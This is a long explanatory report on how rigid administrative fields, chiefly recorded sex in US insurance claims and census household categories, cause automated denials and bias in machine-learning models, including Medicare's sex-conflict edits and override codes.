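# How automated decision systems inherit the rigid categories of administrative data

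## What an administrative category field is and how it can be wrong

An administrative category field is a slot in a record that accepts one value from a fixed list. Insurers, hospitals and public agencies use such fields to record people's sex, marital status, relationship to the head of a household, or diagnosis code. An organisation creates the field to run a service, not to describe a person fully. Software then uses the value to pay bills, send reminders or estimate risks. This usually works because most people fit the list well enough for the purpose, but it goes wrong for people who do not. The best-documented example is recorded sex in health care. Recorded sex here means the value in a particular record or document, whatever its source.

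Many transgender men have a cervix. When a clinic screens one of them for cervical cancer, it sends his insurer a claim with a code for the procedure. If the insurer's record lists his sex as M, its software can detect a conflict with the code and refuse payment before any person has looked at the claim. Trans Health Project's *Health Insurance*, a guide from a US advocacy group, describes such refusals as computer-generated denials meant to prevent errors or fraud. A clinic can avert one by adding an override code to indicate that the apparent conflict is not an error.

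If the man bought his plan on the US insurance marketplace, the application copied whatever sex Social Security had on file for him. Some people have found that when they reported a name change, their insurer also changed their sex marker without being asked. So the M could have been recorded without involving anyone who knew anything about his anatomy.

The schema of the insurer's database is the design that determines which fields exist, what each may contain and how they relate. In this case, it allows one sex per member and links every claim to a member. A field's value set is the set of values it accepts. In 2021, according to Trans Health Project, insurers typically offered only two values for sex. Ground truth is the data that a system treats as correct when it makes decisions, learns to make them or is scored on them. A clash between an M and a cervical screening code does not show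 which of the two is wrong, or whether either is. The software refuses the claim because it treats the M as ground truth and checks the claim against it. The terms of cover do not require it to do so because, as the same guide points out, coverage depends on the diagnosis and procedure codes, not on a member's administrative sex.

### Three failures

Suppose the clerk typed M but meant F. This is label noise, in which the recorded value is wrong but the value set contains a correct one. A misspelled word is usually easy to detect because it matches nothing on the list, but a slip in a short code may go unnoticed. *A categorical error sensitivity index (ISEC)* (2026), a paper on manual data entry, defines an error as irrecoverable when the mistyped entry is equally close to two valid categories, or closer to the wrong one. It measures closeness by edit distance, the number of single-character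 changes that turn one string into another. M and F are one change apart, and a mistyped N is one change from each. Statistics built on such entries can be consistent but wrong. These errors are irrecoverable only for software that compares strings, since someone can still ask the patient and enter the right letter.

Now suppose that nobody made an entry error. The M matches the man's driving licence and how he identifies, but his anatomy calls for procedures that the insurer lists under F. The fault lies in the field, which combines attributes that don't always match. In *Sex Trouble*, a critique of how medical machine learning handles sex and gender, Albert and Delano (2022) point out that a single "sex" field in a health record may hold the sex assigned at birth, the administrative gender used for billing, or the patient's gender identity. Before separate identity fields existed, many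 transgender patients may have changed the sex entry to improve their chances of respectful treatment. Clinicians and researchers commonly infer from an M that a patient has a penis, a testosterone level within a certain range, more muscle and a particular pelvic build. Inferring physiology from the field is unreliable for other people too, since women before and after menopause share an F but have different oestrogen levels.

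*Representing sex and gender identity in clinical models* (McClure and Macumber, 2022), presented on behalf of a project at HL7, a body that writes standards for exchanging health data, gives an example of how far the attributes can diverge in one body. A transgender man arrives for a scan and a hospital admission. His gender identity is M, but he needs F for imaging and for setting up devices in the operating room. For the laboratory, the entry is M "or more complicated" because he takes hormones, so no single letter serves every purpose. Changing his record to F might get the screening paid for, but could then attach the wrong normal range to his blood test. Insurance staff sometimes tell members to change their marker back to get a sex-specific service, advice that Trans Health Project calls inaccurate.

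In other cases the value set contains nothing that fits. A person whose passport carries an X has no accurate entry to choose if their insurer accepts only M and F. Lengthening the list helps, but it can introduce a small new error by putting different cases under one value. The minimum list that McClure and Macumber propose for recorded sex has F, M, X and a sign for an absent value, but X covers both people whose documents mark them as nonbinary or intersex and people whose value is simply unspecified.

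A merged field and a missing value are both categorical misspecification, which means that no available value can correct the mismatch. If one of the available values would be right for every use of the field, the problem is label noise instead. If different uses need different values, the field merges too much, and if some use needs a value that the set lacks, the list is too short. The distinction matters in practice because adding more records can dilute random errors but will repeat the error caused by a merged field.

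Machine learning researchers make a similar distinction. *Open set label noise learning with robust sample selection and margin-guided module* (2025) separates closed-set noise, where a picture labelled "cat" shows a dog and "dog" is on the list, from open-set noise, where the picture shows something that has no class on the list. This report calls only the first case noise and the second a missing value, because the first needs relabelling and the second needs a new list. Neither machine learning term covers a merged field, since both assume that each item has one true class, whereas the right entry for the man in the clinic depends on who is asking and why.

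### The head of the household

A June 1971 census form in the World Bank's microdata library asks for each person's relationship to the "head of household". The head is the husband in a married couple, the parent where a single parent lives with unmarried children, or any member of a group who share a dwelling equally. This one field therefore combines a rule about marriage, a rule about parenthood and an arbitrary choice. US forms were similar. According to the Population Reference Bureau, only the husband in a married couple could be the head in 1960 and 1970, and the list of relationships included "Wife of Head" but not "Husband of Head".

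All three failures occur here. A respondent who marked a grandchild as a son on the 1971 form produced label noise, because the form had a circle for grandchildren. A married woman who owned and ran the house could not enter herself as head on the US form, because the list had no value for her husband. The word "head" also conflated whoever the form's rule selected with what readers took the word to mean. *Decapitating the U.S. Census Bureau's "Head of Household"* (Presser, 1998), a history of the feminist campaign against the term, records the objection that it implied an authority structure which the Bureau had imputed and never measured. *Women's Work and Women's Households* (Folbre and Abel) cites a 1976 report in which a group of social scientists complained that the term had only "a subjective, intuitive meaning".

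HistoryForge's *Relationship Codes*, a transcription of the 1950 census procedures, includes a rule for the few cases in which an enumerator had listed a woman as head although her husband lived with her. The census office changed her entry to "wife" and made him the head. This looks like a correction of label noise, but it overwrote what may well have been an accurate observation, because the scheme did not allow a woman living with her husband to be the head.

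The Census Bureau dropped the term in 1980, citing the greater sharing of household responsibilities among adults. Its *Definitions and Explanations* defines the replacement, "householder", as a person in whose name the home is owned or rented, who in a married couple may be either spouse. The new field records something narrower, which a respondent can check. But each household must still have exactly one householder, and the choice can change how the household is classified. The Bureau requires a family household to contain someone related to the householder by birth, marriage or adoption. If an unmarried couple jointly rents a flat and lives there with the woman's child from an earlier relationship, they count as a family household only if she is the householder.

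### Five places where a field enters a decision

An ill-fitting value causes harm when a system uses it, most visibly when it determines whether someone is eligible for a service, as with the refused claim. It can also exclude people earlier and less visibly. The Canadian Cancer Society's *As a trans man or non-binary person assigned female at birth* notes that people whose medical records list them as men may not get reminders for cervical screening. A man who never gets the reminder may never make a claim, and so may never receive a denial he could contest.

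The field may also be an input from which a model computes a prediction. Epic, a large US vendor of electronic health record software, trained a family of models called Comet on 115 billion medical events from 118 million patients. Waxler, Blazek and colleagues (2025) explain in *Generative Medical Event Models Improve with Scale* that each patient's history begins with a few demographic tokens, and the one for sex takes one of six values: male, female, unknown, masked, other or unspecified. Comet then generates possible futures from that history, diagnosis by diagnosis and test by test. A field can also affect a model less directly. Some laboratory tests use sex-specific normal ranges, and Albert and Delano warn that a model which takes its thresholds from the "sex" field could be wrong for whole groups of patients without any clinician noticing.

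The field can also shape the training label, the outcome that a model learns to predict. Researchers ask whether such a label has construct validity, which *A Validity Perspective on Evaluating the Justified Use of Data-driven Decision-making Algorithms* (2022) explains as whether a measure captures what its user meant to measure. Comet's evaluation used diagnosis codes, visit types and demographics to define who had a disease, and Waxler and colleagues acknowledge that these do not always match what happened. *Ground(less) Truth* (2023) uses causal diagrams to trace how measurement error in a label interacts with other problems, including selection bias and the effects of earlier interventions. The screening claim suggests how serious this interaction can be. If an insurer trained a fraud detector on its own past denials, the training data would include the man's claim as an example of improper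 billing. The M would then affect both the input and the label, so the detector would score well for repeating the mistake.

Evaluators use the same field to form groups. *EHR2Path* (2025), which models patients' hospital trajectories, compares results for men and women as recorded in MIMIC-IV, a US hospital database. Accuracy in predicting emergency department admission was 0.67 for men and 0.69 for women, and the comparison found no systematic degradation in either group. This is fair evidence about the two recorded groups, but hardly any about people whom the record puts in the wrong group. A model could fail for every man with a cervix and the accuracy for men would barely change, because there are few of them. Waxler and colleagues measured only Comet's aggregate performance and left subpopulations to later work.

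Finally, the field can be used to decide whether two records belong to one person. McClure and Macumber list determining a patient's identity among the uses of recorded sex, along with ordering and billing. Suppose the man has updated his marker with his insurer but not with the hospital that treated him ten years ago. A matching rule that requires the markers to agree will treat him as two patients, each with only part of his history, and his present doctor may not see an old abnormal screening result. Cosmos, the collection used to train Comet, joins records from 310 health systems. If such a split occurred there, the training data would already contain him as two patients with incomplete histories.

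### Reading a rule and probing a model

The insurer's check is a written rule that denies a claim if the sex is M, the procedure is on the list for F and there is no override code. Anyone who can get hold of the rule can see which field it uses and to what effect. Social Explorer, an archive of census data, reproduces the editing instructions for the 1960 US census, under which the computer treated household heads with wives present as married regardless of their original entries. More than sixty years later, a reader can still work out whose answers that rule overwrote. A legible rule may still be bad, but people can find the fault, argue about it and add an exception.

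A learned model contains no such line. Comet's largest version has a billion parameters, and none is labeled "sex", so somebody has to run an experiment to learn how the field affects the model.

*Auditing Sex/Gender Disparities in Emergency Triage with LLM-based Paired Comparisons* (Guerra-Adames, Avalos-Fernandez and colleagues, 2025) describes a test of whether a patient's sex affects predicted triage scores. The researchers trained a language model to reproduce the urgency scores that staff at Bordeaux University Hospital had recorded for emergency patients, on a scale from 1 (most urgent) to 5. A second model rewrote 72,444 test records, switching the patient's sex and leaving the clinical content unchanged. The switch altered the predicted score in 8.4% of pairs. Some of that may be sensitivity to rewording, since changing a patient's sex in French also changes articles, adjectives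 and participles. Rewording less easily explains the direction of the changes. The female version was 1.1 percentage points more likely than the male version to get the less urgent score, and 2.2 points more likely in a repeat on US records. The average shift in the French data was about a hundredth of a point, which the researchers consider unlikely to matter for any one patient. They also stress that they measured documented decisions, not nurses' conduct at the bedside.

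More strangely, the direction of the effect depended on which part of the record they changed. When they flipped only the sex field, predicted scores moved towards "less urgent" more often than towards "more urgent", by 3.8 points, whether the flip was from male to female or from female to male. When they changed only the gendered words in the notes, scores moved towards "more urgent" more often, by 10 to 12 points, again for flips in either direction. No one would write this pattern as a rule or could have found it by inspecting the model.

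In *Elucidating Mechanisms of Demographic Bias in LLMs for Healthcare*, Ahsan, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2025) altered a language model's activations, the intermediate numbers it computes while reading a prompt. They replaced some of these with activations from the sentence "The patient is Male". When they did this at one middle layer and scaled up the inserted numbers, every invented patient with multiple sclerosis changed from female to male. Activations from the words "prostate cancer" had the same effect, so the model picks up sex from a diagnosis as well as from a sex marker.

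Deleting the field may not fully solve the problem, because a model can recover some attributes from the rest of the record. Deletion does help in some cases. When Guerra-Adames and colleagues retrained their model on records stripped of sex markers, the gap between male and female versions vanished. But Ahsan and colleagues cite earlier work in which language models could predict a patient's race from clinical notes even after every explicit mention had been removed. When a record has an M beside a cervical screening code, the model receives two conflicting signals, and its designers may not know which one has more influence on the output.

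Ordinary data checks are little help with the man's record, because there is no mistake behind the conflict. The M is in the value set, the required fields are full, and the procedure code is correct for what the clinic did. KFF Health News' *Despite Obamacare Promise, Transgender People Have Trouble Getting Some Care* reports that some people who had changed the marker on their insurance ID called their insurers after a denial to explain, with limited success. One man in the article switched his own ID to male only after a hysterectomy. The insurer's software could pay such a claim, refuse it, or abstain, which means referring the case to a person or asking for more information. Neither the schema nor the rule specifies which of these a system should do when a record is well formed but does not describe the person.

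## What database designers and sociologists say about fixed categories

A well-formed record can fail to describe a person because its designers built it for a particular job and left out whatever that job did not need. The database researcher William Kent made this argument about databases in general in *Data and Reality* (1978). He compared data structures to maps, which draw highways in red and run county lines down the middle of rivers. He regarded data models as tools, and thought people keep a tool because its benefits outweigh its drawbacks, whether or not it is complete.

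One of William Kent's examples, quoted in Computer Things' *Why You Should Read "Data and Reality"* (2022), is a library that owns five copies of a novel printed in two volumes. It is correct to count one book as the author wrote it, two in the title files, or ten on the shelves. A designer has to choose one of these meanings before anyone can create a "book" record, and a catalogue and a stock check need different ones. The word "plane" also has more than one meaning. A passenger who catches the same plane every Friday may board a different aircraft each week, but a mechanic who services the same plane every Friday works on the same aircraft. "Sex" in a health record is similar, since a billing clerk and a laboratory technician use the word for different things.

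Kent argued that people see the world differently but can agree on enough of it for a given purpose, especially when the purpose is narrow and few people are involved. Warehouse staff can settle what counts as an item, but a multinational company that wants consistent data on personnel, production and sales will find agreement harder. He therefore expected more trouble as technology connected more people and purposes. Comet's training data, pooled from hundreds of health systems, is the kind of case he had in mind. Kent also wondered whether computerised files cause more trouble than paper ones because they cut out conversations with secretaries and clerks about what the entries mean.

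Kent (1979), in *Limitations of Record Based Information Models*, traced the problem to the assumptions that every record of a given type has the same fields and that a given field holds the same kind of value in every record. The first assumption fails for clothing, because a hat has no inseam and socks have no collar. The second fails for company cars if some belong to employees, who have six-digit numbers, and others to departments, which have four-character codes. People present a different problem, because one person can be an employee, a customer and a stockholder at once. If a company keeps employees and stockholders in separate files, a committee with five of each could have anywhere from five to ten members.

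Users rarely blame the tool for such difficulties. Kent wrote in the 1978 book that much of what passes for learning a system is learning to accept its assumptions as fact and to dismiss the cases where they fail. Insurance staff do this when they tell a transgender member to change his marker back.

### One null for several kinds of absence

When no value fits, a clerk may be able to leave the field empty. E. F. Codd, whose relational model of 1970 underlies most business databases, wanted a formal way to handle empty fields. Wragg's *Are Nulls Evil* describes Codd's proposal to combine a special marker, null, with a logic that has more than two truth values. In SQL, the standard language for querying relational databases, comparing null with any value yields "unknown" instead of true or false, and a query returns only the rows for which its condition is true.

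Suppose an insurer has 100 members, of whom 52 are recorded as F, 45 as M and three as null. A query for members whose sex is F returns 52 people, and a query for members whose sex is not F returns 45. The other three appear on neither list, so a mailing based on either one will miss them.

In *The Null Wars*, Kent (1990) preferred to treat null as an ordinary value that equals itself. Under this rule, a search for married couples who share a birthday also returns couples with no recorded birthdays, unless the programmer excludes them. Kent conceded that programmers would sometimes forget to do this, but he thought it worse to have an equals sign that worked differently for one value. Applied to health records, his rule, unlike SQL's, keeps patients with no recorded sex in the comparison, but a program that matches records could count two strangers as agreeing on sex because both fields are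 null.

A null marks a value as missing without showing why. In a 1990 paper, Kent imagines a man called Sam whose birthday is not in the database. *Nulls Again* (Kent, 1992) brings Sam back homeless and unemployed, with no address or employer to record. A clerk could find out Sam's birthday, but he has no employer to find. If Sam then moved into a van on a campsite, he could explain where he lived, but an address field that accepted only numbered streets could not record it. The same null would cover the unknown birthday, the nonexistent employer and the home that doesn't fit the field. Yet the clerk should ask about the birthday, stop asking about the employer and get someone to change the address field.

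Codd later divided null into an A-mark, for a value that applies but is missing, and an I-mark, for a property that does not apply. He added a fourth truth value to handle the difference, but SQL kept a single null. *CS319 Missing info without NULL*, a set of lecture slides from the University of Warwick, raises the question of how many reasons there can be for something to be missing. "None of these" would need a mark of its own. The slides also identify a contradiction in Codd's rules. He required every table to have a primary key, which identifies each row and cannot contain nulls. A list of the different religions among a hospital's patients has only one column, so religion must be the key, but some patients may have no religion on file, which would put a null in the key.

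An international coding scheme for sex distinguishes unknown values from inapplicable ones. *Chapter 13*, the part of an online SQL manual that deals with nulls, lists the codes as 0 for unknown, 1 for male, 2 for female and 9 for not applicable. A person whose passport carries an X still has no accurate code, because 0 would imply that nobody knows the marker and 9 that the person has none. This suggests that if that person is coded 0, a program that fills gaps in data by estimating the likeliest value will treat the 0 as a gap and assign the person M or F.

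### Other, not elsewhere classified

Many lists avoid empty fields by ending with a value for everything left over. In *Sorting Things Out* (1999), Geoffrey Bowker and Susan Leigh Star studied such lists, including the International Classification of Diseases, which countries use to code illnesses and causes of death. They found that no working system met the ideal of one consistent principle, no overlaps and a place for everything. Residual categories such as "other" and "not elsewhere classified" make a list formally complete, so a doctor can always enter something. But the cases in a residual category may have nothing in common except that the list has no better place for them. A model trained on such a field will still learn one set of associations for all of them. This would apply to the "other" in Comet's sex token.

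Bowker and Star also used the term "torque" for the strain on a person whose life and classification conflict. They described it in tuberculosis patients and in people classified by race under apartheid. South Africa's Population Registration Act of 1950 assigned everyone to a racial group, which determined where they could live, whom they could marry and which schools they could attend. In 1966 officials reclassified Sandra Laing, a ten-year-old whose parents were both legally white, as Coloured, and she had to leave her white school. The next year a new law gave priority to descent, and she was reclassified as white, although neither her body nor her parentage had changed.

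An insurer's sex marker has nothing like that power, but the mechanism is the same, because in both cases several institutions act on one value that the person cannot easily control. Bowker and Star's account implies that the strain should be worst where many systems copy a field and correct it at different times. For example, a man whose insurer and old hospital hold different markers may have to explain himself to both.

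A state can also change people to fit its categories. James C. Scott, a political scientist, argued in *Seeing Like a State* (1998) that governments simplify societies to make them "legible", so that officials can tax, conscript and administer people without local knowledge. In his best-known example, foresters in Prussia and Saxony who cared about timber yields worked out tables based on a standard tree, then planted forests to match, with one species in straight rows. The first generation of trees grew well, but later ones did badly because the planting had destroyed much of what kept the soil fertile. Officials treated people similarly in the Philippines, where the Spanish governor ordered inhabitants in 1849 to take permanent surnames from a printed catalogue. The list of allowed surnames existed before many people had those names.

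If Scott's argument holds for software, people will adjust what they enter to fit what the system accepts. If enough members choose the marker that gets their claims paid, the insurer will see fewer conflicts and its data will look cleaner, but the field will not describe its members any better. Scott did not think legibility alone led to disaster. The worst cases he studied also involved great confidence in planning, an authoritarian state and a public too weak to resist.

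The lists also reflect the views of the officials who draw them up. *A Critical Field Guide for Working with Machine Learning Datasets* (Ciston, 2025) cites research by Wouter Van Rossem and Annalisa Pelizza on how European countries record migrants. Some countries had more specific categories than others for education or marital status, and Van Rossem and Pelizza related these differences to how each country perceived the people it was recording.

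People, unlike the trees in a forester's table, often know how an institution has classified them. They respond to the classification, and their responses change what it has to describe. The philosopher Ian Hacking, who began writing about this in *Making Up People* (1986), called it a looping effect. His main example was multiple personality. In a later essay he recalled that patients diagnosed in the early 1970s had two or three personalities each, and that within a decade the average was 17. The patients' new symptoms then became part of the standard description of the disorder.

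If Hacking is right, a value set can go out of date because people have used it. Once an agency offers X as a marker, some people who had settled for M or F will ask for it, and some may come to think of themselves differently because it exists. A model trained on earlier records would then misjudge both the size of the group and who belongs to it. This looping is hard to detect in a database, because a rising count of X markers could reflect a change in people, a change in what they are willing to report, or a shorter form to fill out.

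### The constructed ground truth

Kent's argument about databases has recently reappeared in machine learning. In their conference paper *Position*, Högberg, Johnson and Wagstaff (2026) argue that every ground truth is a human construction. They reason that somebody has to decide which sources of knowledge are legitimate, how to interpret observations, which values to record and who may assign them. Any of these decisions could have been made differently, which would have produced a different ground truth for the same task.

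Högberg and colleagues give the example of a much-used dataset that describes mushrooms and labels each as edible or poisonous. Its compiler took the labels from a field guide that also had a class for mushrooms of unknown edibility, and put those under "poisonous". Nobody kept a record of which ones they were. Merging the classes makes sense for someone deciding what to eat, but it could mislead a researcher studying which features go with toxins. Like SQL's null, the "poisonous" label covers both a known fact and a gap in knowledge. Högberg and colleagues point out that nobody knows how many published results would have changed if the compiler had kept all three classes.

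In another example, researchers trained a model to sort Martian terrain into 14 types, and it reached 74% accuracy. They then grouped the same pixels into five broader types and trained a new model, which reached 92%. Högberg and colleagues say that nobody can tell which ground truth is right without knowing what it will be used for. People choosing a landing site for a rover would have to decide which distinctions they could do without. The higher score doesn't mean that the second model was better at recognizing terrain, since its task was coarser. An insurer that accepts only M and F may likewise get a good accuracy figure partly because its list leaves out the hard cases.

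Högberg and colleagues make four main recommendations. Researchers should acknowledge that ground truths are constructed, and they should build several for the same problem and compare the results. They should also develop a standard vocabulary for the limits of ground truths and a standard way for dataset creators to specify suitable uses. Machine learning courses should teach all this. Högberg and colleagues answer the objection that this is too much work by arguing that the extra work should be weighed against the consequences of overrating a model. They cite a case in which undocumented processing had made public MRI data artificially easy, and performance fell by 47% on newly collected scans.

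Constructed data can still be reliable. A bank balance is a human construction, and it is a reliable guide to whether a payment will clear. Högberg and colleagues accept this and propose the term "situated reliability" for data that are reliable in a particular context. An "M" copied from a driving licence may be reliable for matching a patient to that licence but unreliable for deciding whether the patient has a cervix. Högberg and colleagues are especially wary of census and medical records that machine learning researchers reuse, because the records were collected for a different purpose and two hospitals may apply the same label differently.

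The position's weakness is that it applies equally to every dataset. If all ground truths are constructed, pointing out that one is constructed does not show that it is worse than another. Situated reliability does not show this either, because Högberg and colleagues say that it is not a quantity. Their recommendation to compare several ground truths is more useful because it can produce a result. A hospital could score a model against recorded sex and then against a list of the organs each patient has. If the scores barely differed, the choice of ground truth would matter little for that model's overall performance, though the hospital would still have to look separately at the patients for whom the two sources disagree.

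### What fixed lists make possible

*The What and Why of Categories*, a textbook chapter, defines categories as groups of things that people treat as equivalent for some purpose, even though they differ. The cases for and against fixed categories both start from that fact. Without such groups, nobody could count anything. A health ministry can compare deaths from tuberculosis in two countries only if doctors in both code the disease the same way. A laboratory can send a result to a hospital it has never dealt with because both use the same codes. A fraud check needs values that a program can compare. The same check that wrongly refuses a man's cervical screening may also catch a bill sent for the wrong patient.

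Critics of a classification also need categories. If no record distinguishes transgender men from other men, an insurer can truthfully say it has no evidence that it refuses transgender men more often. Scott granted that a state needs a legible society whether it means to plunder people or look after them. Bowker and Star regarded classification as a basic human activity. Rather than abolish it, they wanted the people who run a system to keep its choices visible and open to revision.

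Kent's 1979 paper explains the drawbacks of replacing strict fields with free text. The company with the awkward cars could let its "assigned to" field accept any string of characters. Employee numbers and department codes would then both fit, but the database could no longer check their format, look up the matching record or verify that the employee exists. Kent observed that only the users and the code in their programs would be able to tell the two kinds of entry apart. The company would still be sorting its cars into two kinds, but the rules for doing so would be spread across any number of separate programs instead of written in the schema, where one person can read them.

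Kent complained that a computer of his day could do little with a "comments" field except search it for words. A language model can now read the comments in a patient's record, but it classifies people as it reads. It may infer a patient's sex from a diagnosis, as the model that Ahsan and colleagues examined did. Patients can ask to see a sex field and have it corrected, but they have no comparable way to find or correct that inference.

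Categories also differ in how easily they can be changed once they prove wrong. *Implementing Categories*, from the same textbook, notes that lawmakers sometimes leave legal categories open on purpose so that courts can develop them, whereas data schemas tend to define theirs rigidly. A judge who meets an unforeseen case can extend a definition and give reasons, but a claims program has to apply its existing list until someone rewrites it. Hospitals have begun to rewrite their lists for sex and gender.

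Conceptual arguments cannot show how urgent such rewriting is. Kent, Scott and the others chose their examples because the misfit in them is easy to see, so the examples help explain how misfit arises but are a poor guide to how common it is. Of two insurers with the same schema and rule, one might refuse a handful of valid claims a year and the other thousands. The difference would depend on who their members are, how often the rule fires and how many refusals the staff reverse. Finding out how the refusals affect members would take claims data and interviews.

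## How insurers' claim checks use a patient's recorded sex

Medicare, the US federal insurance programme for people over 65 and some disabled people, publishes specifications for the software that checks its claims. These documents explain how a sex marker can block a valid claim, but not how often this happens. Several private insurers and state programmes have adopted Medicare's way of handling a mismatch between a patient's recorded sex and a claim.

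A claim edit is an automatic check that compares fields on a medical bill and pays, returns or denies it. For a sex edit, the insurer takes the patient's sex from the record it created at enrollment. A coder at the clinic enters diagnosis and procedure codes for the visit on the claim. The insurer's software looks up each code in a table that marks some codes as female-only and others as male-only. If a patient recorded as male has a female-only code, the software returns the claim for correction or denies it.

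The clinic and the insurer each keep a record of the patient's sex, and the two records can disagree. In Outpatient Facility Coding Alert's *Use This Modifier for Transgender Screening Mammograms*, a subscriber asks about a patient whom the practice had listed as female and the insurer as male. The insurer had denied a screening mammogram because of the mismatch, which the practice could not have detected from its own file.

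Insurers give their reason for denying a claim as a code from a standard national list. Code 7 means the procedure is inconsistent with the patient's gender, and code 10 means the diagnosis is. Both are worded as though the recorded sex is correct and the clinic's code is what conflicts with it.

### What was on the lists

The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs Medicare, printed its outpatient lists when it abolished them. In CMS's *April 2024 Integrated Outpatient Code Editor (I/OCE) Specifications Version 25.1* (2024), the female-only diagnoses fill 45 pages and the male-only diagnoses fill seven. Pregnancy probably accounts for much of the difference, since it has thousands of codes.

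Many of the female-only entries name an organ, as in cancer of the cervix. Others refer to menstruation or childbirth, as in menstrual migraine or postpartum depression. An M beside one of these codes could mean the coder mistyped the code, the hospital billed for the wrong patient, or the patient is a transgender man. The edit was meant to catch the first two. Rihanek's *FY 2025 Final IPPS Rule*, an article for the medical terminology company IMO Health, describes the inpatient version as a way to detect inconsistencies between a patient's sex and any diagnosis or procedure on the record. The check is simple and can stop errors such as a bill for a hysterectomy on a man who never had a uterus.

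Breast cancer was on the list for a different reason. Men get it too, but US diagnosis codes separate female breasts from male ones, so the coder has to decide the patient's sex before choosing a code. The edit then compares that decision with the sex in the insurer's records. If the insurer returned a claim for a transgender man's breast cancer, the coder could replace the female code with the male one and resubmit it. This would remove the conflict without adding any information about the patient or the tumour.

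### Medicare's override codes

CMS's *Instructions Regarding Processing Claims Rejecting for Gender/Procedure Conflict* (2009), also known as Change Request 6638, acknowledged that the agency's edits were inappropriately denying valid claims for transgender or intersex patients. Intersex people are born with sex characteristics that do not fit the usual definition of male or female. CMS did not change the lists, but told providers to use two override codes from April 2010.

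Hospitals and other institutions got condition code 45, which applies to a whole claim. CMS listed it as "Ambiguous Gender Category". When a hospital put it on an outpatient claim, Medicare's processing system sent a flag to the Integrated Outpatient Code Editor, the program that checks those bills, and the editor skipped its sex checks. The Common Working File, a central Medicare system, also overrode its own sex checks, but all other checks still ran.

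Doctors and other professionals, who bill on a different form, used the KX modifier, a two-letter code that goes on the line for a particular procedure. If that procedure or the diagnosis conflicted with the patient's recorded sex, the contractor processing the claim and the Common Working File both had to override the conflict for that line. A sex conflict on a line without the modifier would still stop that line.

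Code 45 is one of many codes that a hospital can use to report circumstances about a bill, and some of the others also mark exceptions to what the form's designers expected. Code 18 is for a dependent spouse who does not use her husband's surname, and code 19 is for a dependent child who does not have the father's. Like the census rule about heads of household, these codes preserve an assumption about families, because they treat a different surname as an exception to be recorded.

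Instructions for inpatient claims took longer. CMS issued a first version of the 2009 instructions in October, then replaced it in December to remove every reference to the Medicare Code Editor, the program that checks inpatient bills. CMS said this was because the editor "can't make the required changes". From April 2010, a hospital could therefore use code 45 to report a transgender man's outpatient screening, but it had no equivalent instruction if he was admitted for surgery.

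CMS worked around the problem with *Instructions Regarding the Processing of Inpatient Claims for Gender/Procedure Conflict* (2010), or Change Request 6917, which took effect that October. The editor still flagged the conflict, but the system around it overrode the flag if the claim included code 45. The override applied only if the sex edit was the sole edit on the claim. If the same man's hospital bill also listed a principal diagnosis that Medicare does not accept, the hospital would presumably have to correct the diagnosis before code 45 could take effect.

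In July 2023, the National Uniform Billing Committee, which maintains the codes for institutional bills, changed the title of code 45 to "Gender Incongruence". Billing Beat's *Gender-Specific Services* (2023) gives the new definition as a "marked and persistent incongruence between an individual's experienced gender and sex at birth". This closely follows the World Health Organization's wording for a diagnosis, although the code serves to note that a billing conflict is intentional.

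The new title is less crude, but the definition leaves out some people the edit can affect. An intersex woman with an M on file may have no incongruence between her experienced gender and her sex at birth, and neither does a woman whose insurer typed M by mistake. Both could have a valid claim refused, and neither fits the code that would get it paid, at least as the definition is written. Hospitals may well interpret it generously. When DecisionHealth, a publisher for medical practices, covered the change, it still addressed practices that treat intersex patients and told coders to keep using code 45 when appropriate.

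### Whether Medicare still runs the edits

CMS's *July 2023 Integrated Outpatient Code Editor (I/OCE) Specifications Version 24.2* (2023), issued for the same month that code 45 was renamed, includes a table of additions to the female-only procedures. CMS switched off both outpatient sex edits, number 3 for diagnoses and number 8 for procedures, from 1 April 2024. It gave no reason in its April notice, which has one line on each edit.

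Medicare's inpatient sex edit ended on 1 October 2024, according to both Rihanek and RapidClaims' *ICD-10-CM coding rules*, a vendor's guide to the editor. Medicare kept the age checks in the same program. RapidClaims lists 2,543 maternity diagnoses that the editor flags in patients younger than 9 or older than 64, so it can still flag a pregnancy at 70, but it no longer flags one because the patient is recorded as male.

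The sex edits appear to have stayed off. CMS's *July 2026 Integrated Outpatient Code Editor (I/OCE) Specifications Version 27.2* (2026) lists ten tasks for the agency's contractors, and none mentions a sex check. But each release of the software keeps about seven years of earlier versions, and contractors process a claim with the version for the date of treatment. The July 2026 release goes back to October 2019, so it should still contain the sex edits for treatment before April 2024. If CMS keeps to this schedule, the first release without them will come in January 2031. The old edits should matter only for late corrections and disputes.

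A patient's recorded sex can no longer trigger the old inpatient edit, but CMS still uses it to calculate what the hospital is paid. For patients discharged from April 2026, CMS assigns each hospital stay to a payment group using the patient's age, sex and discharge status, along with the codes on the bill.

It is less clear whether sex checks still apply to doctors' bills, which do not go through either of the hospital editors. Under Change Request 6638, Medicare's contractors and the Common Working File handled the sex checks for these bills, and the April 2024 notice assigned no work to the Common Working File's maintainers. The end of the hospital edits therefore doesn't prove that a doctor can safely leave KX off a Medicare claim. Hospitals also have some reason to keep using code 45, since the Common Working File had sex checks for their claims too.

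### Insurers that kept the check

Medicare's change did not bind private insurers, and some of the companies that supply their software disagreed with it. Rihanek writes that IMO Health will continue to support sex-conflict edits because it sees value in them. The article gives no figure for the genuine errors these edits catch, and without one nobody can tell whether IMO Health or Medicare made the better trade-off.

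Some plans still use the earlier rules. *Billing for Gender Discordant Claims* (2023), a policy from the Utah insurer U of U Health Plans, requires the KX modifier from professionals and condition code 45 from institutions. It applies to any procedure that the American Medical Association's code book marks with a male or female symbol, so it does not depend on Medicare's lists. The policy gives the example of a transgender man whose insurer rejects a medically necessary pelvic examination.

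Mountain Health Co-Op's *Billing for Gender Discordant Claims* (2024) is nearly the same text. Both documents call the standard hospital form, the UB-04, a "UB 40" in the same sentence, so one insurer probably copied the other or both copied a third. Mountain Health Co-Op reviewed its version in July 2025 and kept a statement that CMS normally rejects claims with a sex mismatch, but for hospital claims, both of Medicare's code editors had stopped checking for mismatches by October 2024. An insurer can inherit a rule and keep citing Medicare for it after Medicare has dropped it.

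State Medicaid programmes, which insure people on low incomes, have adopted these codes on their own schedules. Billing Beat's *Medicaid Colorado* (2022) reports that Colorado had to reprocess claims to get them past its sex edits until 29 June 2022, when its system began to accept KX and code 45. By then Medicare had been using them for twelve years.

Priority Health's *Gender-specific services and condition code 45*, last updated in June 2025, describes two ways to prevent an automatic denial when a service conflicts with a member's recorded sex. Providers can use code 45, whether the member has a commercial, Medicare or Medicaid plan. Members can also phone customer service and declare that they are transgender or transitioning. Priority Health then adds this to their record, so that a conflict leads to a review instead of an automatic denial.

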